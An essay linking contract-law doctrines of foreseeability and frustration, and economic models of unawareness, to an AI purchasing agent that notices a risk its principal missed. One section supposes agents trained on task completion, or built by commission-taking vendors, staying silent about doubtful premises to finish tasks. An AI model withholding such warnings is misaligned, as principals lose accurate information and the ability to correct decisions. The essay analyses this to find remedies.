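# Asymmetric foresight between an AI agent and its principal

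## What an instruction takes for granted

Asymmetric foresight occurs when one party to an arrangement foresees, or could foresee, an event that would upset it, and the other does not. Contract lawyers have long dealt with it, mostly when deciding who pays after something has gone wrong. It now also arises between people and AI agents, which are AI systems that act towards a goal someone has set. An agent that reads more than the person instructing it will sometimes notice a problem the person has missed.

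Suppose a firm's buyer tells an AI purchasing agent to prepay a supplier $100,000 for a year's parts. Prepaying saves the firm $20,000 if the supplier delivers, but the firm loses the whole $100,000 if the supplier fails. Before paying, the agent reads court filings about the supplier and puts the chance of insolvency at 30%. The buyer gave the instruction without ever considering that the supplier might fail.

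The firm here is the principal, the person or organisation that an agent acts for and takes instructions from. According to the glossary in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), a legal agency relationship arises when someone gives an agent authority to act for them, and agreements the agent makes within that authority bind the principal. Software called an agent is not necessarily an agent in law, and *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) warns against equating AI systems with human agents. The firm's instruction has a premise, an unstated assumption that the supplier will stay in business long enough to deliver. The supplier's insolvency is a contingency, a possible event that would make the premise false.

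The same instruction also assumes, among other things, that the firm will still need the parts in six months and that the bank account on the invoice belongs to the supplier. Nobody writes these assumptions down. Open Casebook's *Reality and Illusion*, an introductory note for law students, compares a contract to an iceberg, because the parties consciously consider only a tiny fraction of the assumptions it rests on. Careful drafting helps only a little, because drafters miss many more contingencies than they catch.

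Instructions to AI agents have similar gaps. In *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 100 recorded sessions between users and coding agents and found that 56% of the opening instructions left out requirements that later proved necessary. Of the useful requirements that users added later, an agent could have inferred 52% from the project itself. Their main example is close to the prepayment case. A shop's checkout keeps timing out, and the user asks for a module that retries the payment. The request logs show that a timed-out payment has usually gone through, with only the response lost, so a plain retry would charge customers twice. The user's premise was that a timeout means no payment, and the agent could have found the evidence against it by opening the logs. The 56% covers missing requirements of every kind, not just false premises, so it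 is best read as a sign of how incomplete instructions are in general.

### When a failed premise excuses a party

Contract law has rules for contracts whose premises fail. The two standard American versions are § 261 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential 1981 summary of case law, and § 2-615 of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model statute that nearly every US state has enacted for sales of goods. Section 2-615 protects sellers, while § 261 covers any promisor, meaning a party who seeks to be excused from a performance it owes.

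Both go back to *Taylor v. Caldwell*, an English case from 1863. Caldwell had agreed to let Taylor use a London music hall for four concerts, but the hall burned down six days before the first. Open Casebook's *Impossibility, Impractability, and Frustration* reprints the judgment, which excused both sides. The court held that they had contracted on the basis that the hall would continue to exist, and that they evidently had not had such a disaster in mind.

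In *Revolting Developments*, Wirtz (2012) analyzes each element of the modern test for excusing a promisor. An event after the parties make the contract must make performance impracticable, through no fault of the promisor, and a basic assumption of the contract must have been that the event would not happen. Even then, the promisor is not excused if the language of the contract or the circumstances indicate that the promisor had taken on the risk.

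A basic assumption is a premise so central to a contract that its failure can excuse performance. *Krell v. Henry* (1903) shows how courts pick one out. Henry hired rooms on Pall Mall to watch a coronation procession, the King fell ill, and the procession did not take place on the appointed days. The court let Henry off the remaining £50, because both sides had treated the procession as the foundation of the deal. It contrasted a cab hired to take someone to Epsom on Derby Day. The race is the passenger's reason for going, but any other cab would have done as well, so the hire stands even if the race is off. (*Krell* is strictly a case of frustration of purpose, where performance remains possible but has lost its point. The Restatement applies the same basic-assumption test to it.)

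Under the Restatement's commentary, expectations that market conditions or the parties' finances will stay the same ordinarily do not qualify, so the supplier in the prepayment example usually could not plead its own insolvency as an excuse. In *Seitz v. Mark-O-Lite*, which appears in Open Casebook's *Non Performance without Breach*, a sign company lost its only expert sheet-metal worker to illness and still had to pay $7,200 in damages, because another firm could do the work. The court distinguished "the thing cannot be done" from "I cannot do it" and excused only the first. The parts supplier would therefore still owe parts or damages, and the firm would lose its money because an insolvent company cannot pay. This means the example is not a case of impracticability, and only the law's reasoning about foresight carries over to it.

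Impracticability lies somewhere between expensive and impossible. In *Mineral Park v. Howard* (1916), the court excused a buyer who had agreed to dig gravel from a site but struck the water table, which raised the cost tenfold. In *Transatlantic Financing v. United States* (1966), the court found no excuse when the closing of the Suez Canal added about $44,000 to a voyage priced at about $306,000. In a later Suez case, an increase of just under a third was also not enough. Wirtz complains, fairly, that judges tend to compare such percentages with earlier ones and seldom explain why any of them should be the cut-off. Under the official comments to § 2-615, printed in the D.C. Code's *§ 28:2-615*, higher cost alone is no excuse, and neither is a rise or collapse in the market, since fixed-price contracts exist to cover that risk. A severe shortage caused by war, embargo or local crop failure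 can be an excuse.

Fault usually means that the promisor caused the problem itself. One railroad agreed to pay to use another company's Chicago terminal, later chose to hand its passenger trains over to Amtrak, and then stopped paying. The court held the railroad to its agreement.

A contract can list the risks the promisor has accepted, or a court can infer them. Union Carbide sold ethanol at a price that rose with the cost of its raw material, up to a ceiling. When oil prices shot up and the company asked for relief, the court treated the ceiling as proof that the company had accepted the risk of a steep rise. Such an inference needs a clause to support it, and much of the trouble over foresight comes from courts inferring that a party accepted a risk when the contract has no clause about it.

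### The foreseeability bar

Many American courts apply a foreseeability bar, the rule that a foreseeable event does not excuse a promisor from performing. Justice Traynor gave the classic statement for the California Supreme Court in *Lloyd v. Murphy* (1944): "If it was foreseeable there should have been provision for it in the contract". The argument is that people make contracts partly to settle who bears which risks, and someone who can foresee a risk can ask for a clause about it or a better price. If the contract has no such clause, the argument concludes, the promisor must have accepted the risk.

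This reasoning is much older than the modern test. An English court used it in 1646 to hold a tenant to the rent after an enemy army had kept him off the land, since he could have provided for the event in his contract. The court in *Eastern Air Lines v. Gulf Oil* (1975) also relied on it. After war and embargo in the Middle East pushed up the price of crude oil, Gulf threatened to cut off Eastern's jet fuel unless the airline paid more. Gulf's own expert witness testified that "the handwriting was on the wall" by 1969, three years before the parties signed. The court held that a foreseeable contingency falls outside § 2-615, because the party it hurts could have protected itself in the contract. In 2008 a federal appeals court still denied the defence to a promisor with "any reason to anticipate" the facts that made performance impossible.

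Under the UCC's official comments, the excuse similarly depends on the circumstances being unforeseen. It is unavailable when a contingency was "sufficiently foreshadowed at the time of contracting" to count among the business risks the parties had bargained over.

The Restatement rejects the bar as an automatic rule. If nobody could have foreseen an event, that suggests its non-occurrence was a basic assumption, but a promisor may still have an excuse for an event that was foreseeable or even foreseen. In *Transatlantic*, Judge Skelly Wright explained that people leave known risks out of their contracts because they cannot agree on them or are too busy. The parties in that case signed in October 1956, months after Egypt had nationalised the canal, and the judge assumed both knew the area might become dangerous. Their silence did not prove that the carrier had accepted the risk of closure,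 although the carrier's awareness did count against it when the court decided how much extra cost it should absorb. Wirtz agrees with the Restatement and would ask whether the promisor acted reasonably in disregarding the risk.

The bar is most convincing when the promisor chose to stay silent. If a carrier knows the canal may close and still quotes a flat price, it seems fair to hold the carrier to that decision. But if a promisor never thought of the event, the missing clause is poor evidence of what they agreed to. If the iceberg picture is right, most missing clauses concern events the promisor never thought of. A court could still defend the bar by arguing that it gives people a reason to look harder before they sign. That may be a good argument, but it relies on incentives and gives up the claim that the promisor consented.

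### Instructions as incomplete contracts

The comparison between contracts and the instructions people give AI systems comes from *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), by Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Hadfield, a legal scholar. They start from an ideal in economics, the complete contingent contract, which fixes the agent's reward for every action in every possible state of the world. Such a contract would align agent and principal perfectly, but in practice people can hardly ever write one. Their example of an incomplete contract is an order for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The order looks complete, but the parties surely did not mean to require delivery after a hurricane had wiped out the crop, or payment for rotten peas.

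Contracts stay incomplete for several reasons, and according to the paper, most of them have a counterpart in the reward function, the formula that scores an AI system's behaviour in training. People cannot think of everything. Thinking and drafting cost money, so people stop at some point. Some conditions are too hard to describe, or to verify afterwards. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose, expecting to renegotiate or to let a court fill it when they know more. The authors conclude that mistakes in specifying a reward are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", and that designers should plan for them.

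When one person instructs another, implied terms fill the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker whose contract pays for each box carried across a room and doesn't mention a vase that later appears in the way. The worker walks around the vase, knowing that breaking it could mean a bill, a lost job or at least embarrassment. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will ignore the vase. They argue that AI systems will need a way to consult the same norms the worker relies on. *AI Agents and the Law* draws a similar parallel between vague instructions, which the law handles through rules on implied authority and penalties for misbehaviour, and what AI researchers call incomplete objectives.

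Extending the comparison from reward functions to instructions needs some care, because a reward function is fixed in training, whereas an instruction is given in ordinary language to a system that has already learned a good deal about vases. In the prepayment case, the agent has common sense and also knows a fact about the supplier that the buyer doesn't. Economists have studied a similar situation, in which a party to a contract knows of a missing contingency but may keep quiet because raising it would give away valuable information. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield doubt that this carries over neatly to AI, since a machine does not bargain with its designer and the two share a goal, at least in principle. They add that if the machine's stated goal drifts from what the human wants, the two can work against each other, and a sufficiently advanced system might then withhold information.

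The buyer's instruction is also not a contract with the agent, which owes no parts, loses no money and asks for no excuse. Parties to a sale have opposed interests, and courts expect each to protect its own, but the agent is supposed to be on the buyer's side. A court considers a loss after it has happened, while the agent can still ask a clarifying question before any money is spent. Contract law may still be relevant to instructions. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), an article on using AI to fill gaps in contracts, suggests that a principal's instructions could become the operative statement of what the principal intended, with the prompt serving as evidence of the deal.

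An agent that applied the foreseeability bar without noticing these differences would reason that a supplier's bankruptcy is foreseeable and the instruction makes no exception for it, so the firm has accepted the risk and the payment should go ahead. This reasoning closely follows *Lloyd v. Murphy*, but it is wrong here because the buyer did not accept the risk. Only the agent foresaw the insolvency, and it had no part in wording the instruction.

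So whose foresight should count when an instruction is silent, the principal's or the agent's? And must the one who foresees the problem speak?

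## Overlooking a contingency and knowing of one

Both questions depend on why the buyer said nothing about insolvency. The instruction would read the same whether the buyer had forgotten the risk or had weighed it and decided to pay.

### Four reasons for the same silence

Prepaying saves the firm money on average only if the chance of insolvency is below one in six, or about 17%. At the agent's estimate of 30%, the firm loses $16,000 on average, since it has a 70% chance of saving $20,000 and a 30% chance of losing $100,000.

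In the original example, the buyer is unaware of the contingency, meaning the supplier's failure never came to mind. Because the buyer never formed a view, the agent can learn nothing from the buyer's silence about how much risk the firm will take.

A different buyer might have thought about insolvency and put the chance at 2%. On that estimate, prepaying gains the firm $17,600 on average, so the instruction makes sense. The agent can infer from the buyer's silence that they consider the risk too small to matter, which probably means somewhere under 17%. This buyer lacks only the court filings, and the agent can expect them to reconsider after seeing those.

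A buyer may also know that the risk is about 30% and accept it. Perhaps nobody else makes the part, and the buyer hopes the prepayment will keep the supplier in business. Here the silence reflects a decision. The reasoning of *Lloyd v. Murphy* fits this buyer well, and an agent that held up the payment would be interfering with that decision.

Finally, the buyer may be unaware of the risk but able to find out easily. The firm might already subscribe to a credit-rating service, where a two-minute search would have turned up the warning. The agent still can't infer what the firm wants from the buyer's silence, just as it couldn't if the buyer had no way of finding out. The easy search makes it fairer to blame the buyer afterwards, but it doesn't mean the buyer accepted the risk.

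The agent cannot tell from the instruction alone which kind of buyer it is dealing with, but the context may help. A buyer who negotiated a bigger discount to cover the risk, or insured against it, has plainly thought about it, while one who copied last year's instruction and changed the date probably hasn't.

### Foreseen and foreseeable

People foresee an event when they actually have it in mind, and an event is foreseeable if they, or a reasonable person in their position, could have done so. For the buyer with the credit-rating service, insolvency was foreseeable but not foreseen. Lawyers often merge the two in the phrase "knew or should have known", and it isn't obvious what "should have known" means for something a person never thought of.

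*Or Should Have Known*, an essay on the economic analysis of law, argues that the phrase in its title hides a confusion. Standard economics assumes that each person has a complete list of possible events and a probability for each, so people can be caught unprepared only by an event they thought too unlikely. The essay contrasts this with what the economist Israel Kirzner called sheer ignorance, in which an event is missing from the list and the person does not know that anything is missing.

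The essay mainly criticizes Richard Posner, a judge and leading scholar of law and economics. Posner discussed a trespasser who stayed in an unfinished house and suffocated because the builder had joined a gas main to the water pipes. According to Posner, trespassers "cannot weigh costs that are unforeseeable", and this one had "no reason to foresee being asphyxiated". The essay argues that these two statements are inconsistent. In economics, a reason to foresee an event must be some expected benefit from doing so, and anyone who can attach a benefit to foreseeing an event has already foreseen it. If instead everyone's list of possible events is complete, then no event is unforeseeable, and a rule that excuses people from unforeseeable harm never applies.

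This seems right about any particular event that a person has never imagined, but people can have good reason to look for problems in general. A purchasing department can check every supplier's credit without imagining each way a supplier might fail. So "the buyer should have foreseen the insolvency" can sensibly mean that the buyer should have followed a routine that would have revealed it. The essay quotes a similar remark by the English judge Lord Wright, that taking care requires "not necessarily awareness in fact but a duty to be aware".

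On this reading, "should have foreseen" is a criticism of how the buyer went about the job, and it doesn't help an agent work out what the buyer wants.

### A smaller set of possible states

Economists model unawareness by giving the unaware person a smaller set of possible states of the world. Suppose the outcome in the prepayment case depends only on whether the firm will still need the parts and whether the supplier will still be trading. The agent distinguishes four states. The buyer, who never thought about the supplier's survival, distinguishes only two, "needed" and "not needed". Each of the buyer's states corresponds to two of the agent's, which differ only in whether the supplier is still trading.

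Li and Schipper (2026), in *Raising Bidders' Awareness in Second-Price Auctions*, build a model of this kind for auctions in which bidders may not have thought of some feature of the item on sale. A bidder's valuation is a sum with one term for each feature, and an unaware bidder leaves a term out. The buyer who values the prepayment at $20,000 has likewise left out a term for the supplier's insolvency. The agent adds that term, which is zero if the supplier survives and minus $120,000 if it fails, because the firm then loses its payment as well as the saving. With a 30% chance of failure, the term averages minus $36,000, so the total is minus $16,000. The buyer may therefore badly misjudge the value of the deal even with a correct estimate of the chance of needing the parts.

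Being unaware of an event is different from giving it a probability of zero. A buyer who thinks insolvency is impossible can say so and might wonder why the agent is reading court filings, but a buyer who has never thought of insolvency can do neither. Li and Schipper's bidders likewise never consider that a rival may know of a feature they have missed.

For this reason, an unaware person can infer very little from someone else's silence. If a seller refuses to show a test result, buyers usually assume the worst, and economists have argued that this pressure should lead sellers to disclose nearly everything. But Francetich and Schipper (2025) point out in *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure Under Unawareness* that earlier work shows the argument fails when buyers don't know there is anything to test.

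If the agent asks the buyer, "Have you considered insolvency?", the question itself makes the buyer think of it. Li and Schipper give the example of telling a bidder that a neighbor "may or may not have a prescriptive easement" (a right, gained through long use, over someone else's land). The statement is true whatever the facts are, so it contains no information about how likely an easement is, but the bidder now has easements in mind. Similarly, the agent cannot ask whether the buyer has overlooked insolvency without ending the oversight. A buyer who replies "yes, of course" may have first considered insolvency on hearing the question.

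The question also leaves the buyer without a number. Many of these models assume reverse Bayesianism, a rule under which a person who learns of a new possibility keeps the relative odds of the old ones unchanged. Francetich and Schipper give the example of someone who thought two costs equally likely and then hears of a third. The first two must stay equally likely, perhaps at a third each, but the rule does not settle how much probability the new one gets. Similarly, a buyer who hears only the question may guess that the chance of insolvency is 2% and tell the agent to go ahead. To bring the buyer close to 30%, the agent has to pass on what it found in the filings. (A shrewd buyer may wonder why the agent brought up insolvency at all. The principal in Francetich and Schipper's model reasons in just this way.)

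### When the better-informed party speaks

In much of the earlier work on contracts and unawareness, the side offering the contract knows more. An insurer, for example, might mention some risks in a policy and keep quiet about others. In more recent models the agent knows more, which is closer to the prepayment case. The agent in these models has its own interests, and the models show when it gains by telling the principal about something the principal has missed.

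Francetich and Schipper study a buyer who hires a contractor without knowing the contractor's cost per unit, and who has never thought of some of the possible costs. The contractor knows all the possible costs and which ones the buyer has missed. Before the buyer makes an offer, the contractor can point out that other costs are possible, without saying which applies. The buyer then offers a menu of contracts, each with a quantity and a payment, and the contractor picks one or declines them all. Since a contractor with low costs can pretend to have high ones, the buyer has to leave low-cost contractors some extra profit so that they choose the contract meant for them.

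If the buyer has overlooked only high costs, such as those of a hidden difficulty, every contractor with one of those costs speaks up, because nothing on the original menu would cover it. When there are just three possible costs, the cheaper contractors speak up too, since they look better beside an expensive one and can earn more. With more possible costs, a cheaper contractor may do better by staying silent. In an example with five, the cheapest contractor may earn 278.98 by staying silent and 277.92 by speaking, if the buyer concludes that only expensive contractors would raise the subject. If the buyer has overlooked only low costs, such as those of a shortcut, nobody mentions them, because the buyer would respond by offering worse terms.

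*Delegation and Information Disclosure with Unforeseen Contingencies* (Lei and Zhao, 2021) considers an expert who wants freedom of action instead of more money. An investor decides which investments to allow, and the expert then chooses one of them. The state of the economy is a number between 0 (safe) and 1 (risky), with all values equally likely. The expert wants the investment's level of caution to match the state, while the investor wants it higher by a fixed amount, b. The investor knows of only part of the range and doesn't suspect there is more. The expert knows the whole range and can reveal more of it before the investor decides what to allow.

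If the part the investor knows is at least 2b wide, the expert reveals everything. If it is narrower, the expert may reveal everything, nothing or only the safer states. For example, if b is 0.1, an investor who knows of states from 0.3 to 0.7 will hear about all the rest, but one who knows only of states from 0.5 to 0.6 will hear nothing. The less aware investor also delegates more, forbidding a band of investments 0.3 wide, while the other forbids a band 0.4 wide. Both allow options they think the expert would never want, because they see no harm in it.

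This last assumption matters a great deal. Lei and Zhao also consider an investor who permits nothing without a reason and an expert who reveals no more than is useful. When b is 0.1, the expert then reveals everything, however little the investor knew at the start. So the result that the investors who most need advice get the least is partly due to how freely they grant permission.

*Optimal delegation and information transmission under limited awareness* (Auster and Pavoni, 2024) models a principal who has overlooked some of the available actions, rather than contingencies. The agent always wants a higher action than the principal does, such as a more expensive product, and the principal can permit only actions they know of. A fully aware principal would set a cap. The agent's best strategy is to hide the options around that cap and reveal the ones further away. In the simplest version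 of the model, with a bias of 0.1, the ideal cap is 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the principal knows of nothing near the cap, the agent hides everything between about 0.72 and 0.88. The principal then permits the options up to 0.72 and the one at 0.88, as the nearest substitute for the missing 0.8. For example, a purchasing manager might show the boss several basic machines and one luxurious one, leaving out the sensible one in between.

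The trick depends on the principal being unaware of the middle options. A principal who could describe them but wasn't sure whether anyone sold them could permit the whole range up to some limit, although the agent might still try to raise that limit. There is some evidence that financial advisers behave as the model predicts. In a survey of about 1,400 Italian retail investors, Auster and Pavoni found that the less knowledgeable ones reported being offered fewer products, and more extreme ones. These are the investors' own reports, so they don't show that the advisers hid anything on purpose.

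Auster and Pavoni also find that if the principal lists only forbidden actions, the agent has no reason to reveal anything, because it is already free to do whatever the principal hasn't thought of. Letting the agent propose new options later can help, but it also gives the agent a reason to hold some back at the start.

### Paying for bad news

The buyer in Herweg and Schmidt (2018), *Procurement with Unforeseen Contingencies*, is in a better position because she is "aware that she is unaware". She knows that her design may have flaws but not what they are. Two builders bid for the work at auction. Each knows its own costs and may have noticed flaws, which are cheaper to fix before the contract is signed than after. A builder who reports a flaw before the auction gets nothing for it, since the only way to prove the flaw exists is to reveal it. If the builder waits until it holds the contract,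 it can charge for the change, because by then the buyer has no one else to hire.

Suppose a flaw will cost the buyer $50,000 if nobody fixes it, and fixing it costs $10,000 before the contract is signed and $20,000 after. A late repair still leaves a gain of $30,000. If the buyer and builder split that evenly, a builder who keeps quiet and wins the contract makes an extra $15,000. It can therefore cut its bid by $15,000 and may beat a rival who would have done the work more cheaply. If it loses anyway, it never mentions the flaw, and the buyer loses the full $50,000.

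Herweg and Schmidt cite Boston's Big Dig highway project, where design flaws forced more than 3,200 contract changes and added $1.1 billion in unplanned costs. At Berlin's new airport, a construction company waited until it had won the contract to point out that the planned escalators were two feet too short. The airport refused to pay for the change and added three steps instead. It accused the company of withholding the information, but such accusations are hard to prove. Herweg and Schmidt admit that the evidence is mostly anecdotal because contractors have legal reasons not to confess.

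Their remedy is to pay for the information separately from the job. The builders report any flaws they have found to an independent arbitrator in sealed envelopes. If only one builder reports a flaw, the arbitrator pays that builder what it could have made by hiding the flaw and winning, which is $15,000 in the example. If both report it, the arbitrator pays neither. The buyer then corrects the design and holds an auction, which the builder with the lower costs wins.

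The buyer doesn't need to know in advance what sort of flaws to look for, but an expert must be able to recognize a flaw once somebody points it out and estimate how much it matters. Francetich and Schipper doubt that this is always realistic, because studies of real projects show that the parties often disagree about such things afterwards. The builders could also collude by dividing up the flaws so that no two report the same one. $15,000 is also too little to make them search as hard as they should. Herweg and Schmidt show that an efficient search requires a reward equal to the whole benefit of fixing the flaw early, which here is $40,000.

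Piermont (2024), in *Iterated Revelation*, proposes a remedy for a principal with a single adviser. An investor who has never considered exchange rates chooses an asset worth 3 to the investor and 2 to the broker. If the broker explained exchange rates, the investor could earn 5, but the broker would get only 1, so the broker says nothing. Under Piermont's scheme, the investor commits to the original choice unless the broker agrees to replace it, so speaking up can never leave the broker worse off. But the scheme also gives the broker bargaining power, and the broker may reveal things a little at a time to get more out of each step.

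### Why an AI agent might stay silent

In all of these models, the better-informed party stays silent because it benefits from silence. The firm's purchasing agent lacks most of these incentives, since it has no costs to cover, no contract to win and no commission to protect. However, the company that supplies the agent could have similar interests. If an online marketplace offers the agent for free and takes a cut of every purchase, it is in much the same position as Piermont's broker, and it may build the agent to behave as the broker does.

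Training could also favor silence. If developers score an agent on whether it finishes its tasks, and a payment counts as finished once the money has gone out, then an agent that mentions the court filings risks a cancellation, which counts as a failure. The supplier's collapse six months later doesn't affect the score. Such training could produce an agent that keeps quiet about doubtful premises, even though nobody wanted one and the agent doesn't intend to deceive. It would take experiments to find out whether current agents behave this way.

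An agent with this bias would resemble the agents in Lei and Zhao and in Auster and Pavoni, except that it would favor finishing tasks instead of risk or expensive products. Their results about permission would then apply to it too. If the firm listed forbidden actions and allowed everything else, the agent would gain little by pointing out what the list had missed. Developers might also borrow from Herweg and Schmidt by scoring warnings separately from finished tasks and giving more credit to more important warnings. Someone would have to check the warnings afterwards, as the arbitrator does.

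The purchasing agent may also stay silent for a more ordinary reason, which is that it doesn't know exactly what the firm has overlooked. These models leave that explanation out, because Francetich and Schipper's contractor and Lei and Zhao's expert both know exactly what the other side has missed. The purchasing agent may have read the filings, assumed that a professional buyer had seen them too, and so mistaken an oversight for a risk the firm had accepted.

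## Whose foresight contract law asks about

A court reviewing a failed deal has much the same problem as the purchasing agent, because it must also decide what a document's omissions mean. Judges and scholars disagree about whose foresight should count. Many American courts consider only what the promisor could have foreseen. Under the Restatement, as courts now read it, the test is whether both parties made the same assumption. Wirtz would ask whether the promisor's assumption was reasonable. Some economists of law would put the loss on whichever party could bear it more cheaply, with foresight as only one consideration. The choice of test matters most when one party knew more than the other.

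### What the promisor could have foreseen

The classic case for the foreseeability bar, the Supreme Court of California's *Lloyd v. Murphy* (1944), concerned a car dealer's lease. In August 1941, William Murphy rented a site on Wilshire Boulevard for five years to sell and service new cars. The following January, the federal government halted new car sales and then rationed them. The landlords told Murphy he could use the site for any legitimate business or sublet it, and offered to lower the rent, but he left in March and stopped paying.

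The court held him to the lease. When he signed it, the President already had the power to mobilize industry for defense, car makers were converting their factories, and customers were buying early because they expected shortages. The court thought "an experienced automobile dealer" could have foreseen the restrictions, and it was up to Murphy to prove otherwise. (He also lost on a separate ground, that the site was still valuable to him.)

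The court never asked what the landlords had foreseen, although they could have read the same newspapers. Under Justice Traynor's reasoning, their foresight doesn't matter because they were not asking to be excused from anything. The airline's foresight didn't matter in *Eastern Air Lines v. Gulf Oil* either. It also doesn't matter whether the promisor actually had the event in mind. Wirtz notes that the report of the case doesn't show whether Murphy foresaw the restrictions and took the risk or was unaware of it.

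*Sunflower Electric v. Tomlinson Oil* (1981) involved a difference in expertise. Tomlinson, an experienced gas producer, promised an electric cooperative at least three million cubic feet of gas a day for at least four years from a Kansas field that was not yet producing. Each side agreed to build a pipeline at its own expense. Tomlinson had studied twelve wells, only five of which looked promising, and its tests measured short-term flow but not how much gas the field held. The gas soon ran out. Both parties had expected the field to produce enough gas, but the court made Tomlinson pay damages, partly because Tomlinson should have foreseen the problem and partly because it had expertise that the cooperative lacked.

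A Missouri court also said, more generally, in a 1979 coal case that a business trend may be foreseeable to a party with wide experience of the field but not to one with less. Phang (1992) quotes the case at length in *Frustration in English Law*. So even a test applied only to the promisor can produce different results for an expert and a novice.

Some courts require very little for an event to count as foreseeable. The phrase "any reason to anticipate", quoted earlier, comes from *Specialty Beverages v. Pabst* (2008), and it could cover almost any event. In *Bende & Sons v. Crown Recreation* (1982), a train crash destroyed a shipment of combat boots, and the court refused to excuse the seller because the seller could have foreseen a train wreck. In 1949, Judge Clark warned that making promisors prove an event unforeseeable would, taken to its limit, "practically destroy the doctrine". New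 York courts still require an unforeseeable event, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Defenses of impossibility of performance and frustration of purpose*, and the defense seldom gets past the early stages of a lawsuit there.

### When only the promisor knew

In the English case of *Walton Harvey v. Walker and Homfrays* (1931), the owners of a hotel had given an advertising company the right to display a sign on the building for seven years. Before the seven years were up, the local authority bought the hotel under compulsory powers and demolished it. The company sued the owners.

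On the usual textbook account, the hotel's owners knew of the risk of compulsory purchase when they made the contract, and the advertising company did not. The court held that the contract was not frustrated and that the owners had to pay damages, because they could have provided for the risk but did not. The loss of a building had excused both sides in *Taylor v. Caldwell*, but the hotel's owners had made a seven-year promise despite knowing of the risk.

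Courts can disagree about how compulsory purchase affects a land sale even when neither side has special knowledge. *Does Compulsory Acquisition Frustrate a Contract for the Sale of Immovable Property* (2000) contrasts two decisions about land that the state decided to take after the contract was made. The English decision made the buyer complete the purchase, while the Singapore decision treated the sale as frustrated.

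*Walton Harvey* is also in tension with *The Eugenia* (1964), another Suez case, where Lord Denning said that an event need not be unforeseen to frustrate a contract. In his view, the only essential thing is that the parties made no provision for it. Like Judge Wright in *Transatlantic*, he accepted that people sometimes see a danger and still leave it out of the contract. Phang lists *Walton Harvey* as an authority against Lord Denning's view. The two may be easier to reconcile than that suggests, because Lord Denning was discussing parties who had both foreseen the danger, while the advertising company in *Walton Harvey* didn't know of the risk and so had no chance to negotiate over it.

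Phang thinks Lord Denning was wrong. He argues that frustration should cover only events outside the parties' reasonable control, and that a foreseen event is within their control. The hotel's owners could hardly have stopped the local authority, so the relevant control must be over what they promised, which was Traynor's point about clauses. Phang also defines a foreseen event narrowly, as one that a party knew was virtually certain to happen. If the party was less certain, a court has to judge how foreseeable the event was, and knowing that a purchase was possible might not be enough to rule out frustration. The contract scholar Guenter Treitel, whom Phang quotes, would infer that the parties took a risk only if they actually foresaw it or if any person of ordinary intelligence would have thought it likely.

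*Frustration and the question of foresight* (Hall, 1984) starts from Treitel's remarks and proposes a different role for foresight. English law already denies relief to a party that brought the event on itself. As Phang describes the proposal, Hall would make foreseeability part of that rule, so that courts could ask who was responsible for the outcome without inquiring into anyone's state of mind. This would fit the case of the hotel's owners, who did nothing to cause the demolition but were responsible for making an unqualified promise despite a known risk.

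A promisor may have to bear a risk that it foresaw and even mentioned. In *Davis Contractors Ltd. v. Fareham Urban District Council* (1956), reproduced by Trans-Lex, a builder tendering for council houses after the Second World War wrote in a letter that its offer was "subject to adequate supplies of material and labour", but the letter never became part of the contract. When a labor shortage delayed the work and raised its cost, the House of Lords refused to treat the contract as frustrated.

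The leading modern decision is the Court of Appeal's *Edwinton Commercial Corporation v Tsavliris Russ (Worldwide Salvage & Towage) Ltd* (2007), better known as *The Sea Angel*. A salvage company had chartered a ship for twenty days. Near the end of the charter, port authorities in Pakistan unlawfully detained the ship, delaying it by about three months. According to Steamship Mutual, a shipowners' insurer, the salvage company relied on older cases where judges had said that foresight made "very little difference". Lord Justice Rix replied that those cases arose from war, which nobody can negotiate their way out of.

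The salvage company lost. Lloyd's Law Reporter (2007) describes the judgment as taking a "multi-factorial" approach, which weighs several considerations together, including what the parties knew and assumed about the risk when they made the contract. Foreseeability is a matter of degree, and the less foreseeable an event is, the more it favors frustration. One party's private knowledge therefore has no fixed effect in English law, although *Walton Harvey* suggests it will weigh heavily against a promisor who had it.

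### An assumption both parties made

The Restatement refers to a basic assumption "on which the contract was made". Wirtz traces how courts came to require that both parties shared this assumption, beginning with *Taylor v. Caldwell*. The requirement has some appeal because, if both parties assumed an event would not happen, the price probably doesn't compensate either of them for bearing the risk.

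In *City of Savage v. Formanek* (1990), a Minnesota city persuaded wetland owners to accept a special tax, which they expected to recover by selling the land for development. Everyone knew that the Army Corps of Engineers might block the project to protect the wetland, but nobody expected it to, and the city's engineer told the owners so. When the Corps blocked it, the court excused the owners from the tax. They would have lost under a strict foreseeability bar, since they had discussed the event. Under the shared-assumption test, the discussion helped them because it proved what the city had believed.

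Usually the evidence is much weaker. In *Renner v. Kehl* (1986), the buyers of leases in the Arizona desert wanted to grow jojoba, which they expected to need a lot of water. They tested for water only after signing and found too little. The courts let them cancel the deal on the ground that both sides had assumed there was enough. Wirtz doubts that the sellers had assumed this. They knew what the buyers hoped to do, but they may have privately thought the plan was a poor gamble.

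The question is harder still when neither party thought about the event. In *Mineral Park*, presumably nobody had wondered whether the gravel pit would reach water. Some scholars say the parties had a tacit assumption, as a person entering a room assumes there will be a floor. That seems a fair description of people entering rooms, but when a court finds an assumption about an event neither party was aware of, it is mostly describing an absence of thought.

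For facts that already exist when the parties sign, the Restatement also requires that the promisor had no reason to know of them. A court would therefore ask whether a builder who finds quicksand under the site had reason to know of it, but it wouldn't automatically ask whether the builder should have foreseen a later flood. Wirtz sees no good reason for the difference, since people can make careless assumptions about existing facts and future events alike.

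### Whether the promisor's assumption was reasonable

Wirtz would drop both the requirement of a shared assumption and the foreseeability bar. A court would instead ask whether the promisor reasonably assumed that the event wouldn't happen. That depends on whether a sensible promisor would have insisted on a clause about the event, given how likely it was and how much harm it would do.

To show why foresight is the wrong question, Wirtz returns to the combat boots and imagines that the seller had listed 37 things that might go wrong, including a flash flood, a train wreck, a meteor shower and an evil wizard. The foreseeability bar would bind the seller whichever of them happened, because the seller had foreseen them all, so a careful seller would be worse off than a careless one. Under Wirtz's test, the seller could still reasonably ignore a train wreck unless it had some reason to think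 one unusually likely.

Sometimes a reasonable promisor would also make inquiries. The jojoba growers were buying land where nothing was growing, in a dry state, and good tests for water were available, so Wirtz would have held them to the deal whatever the sellers believed. He would also have held Tomlinson to its promise. The company had investigated carefully, but the results were too doubtful to justify an unqualified commitment.

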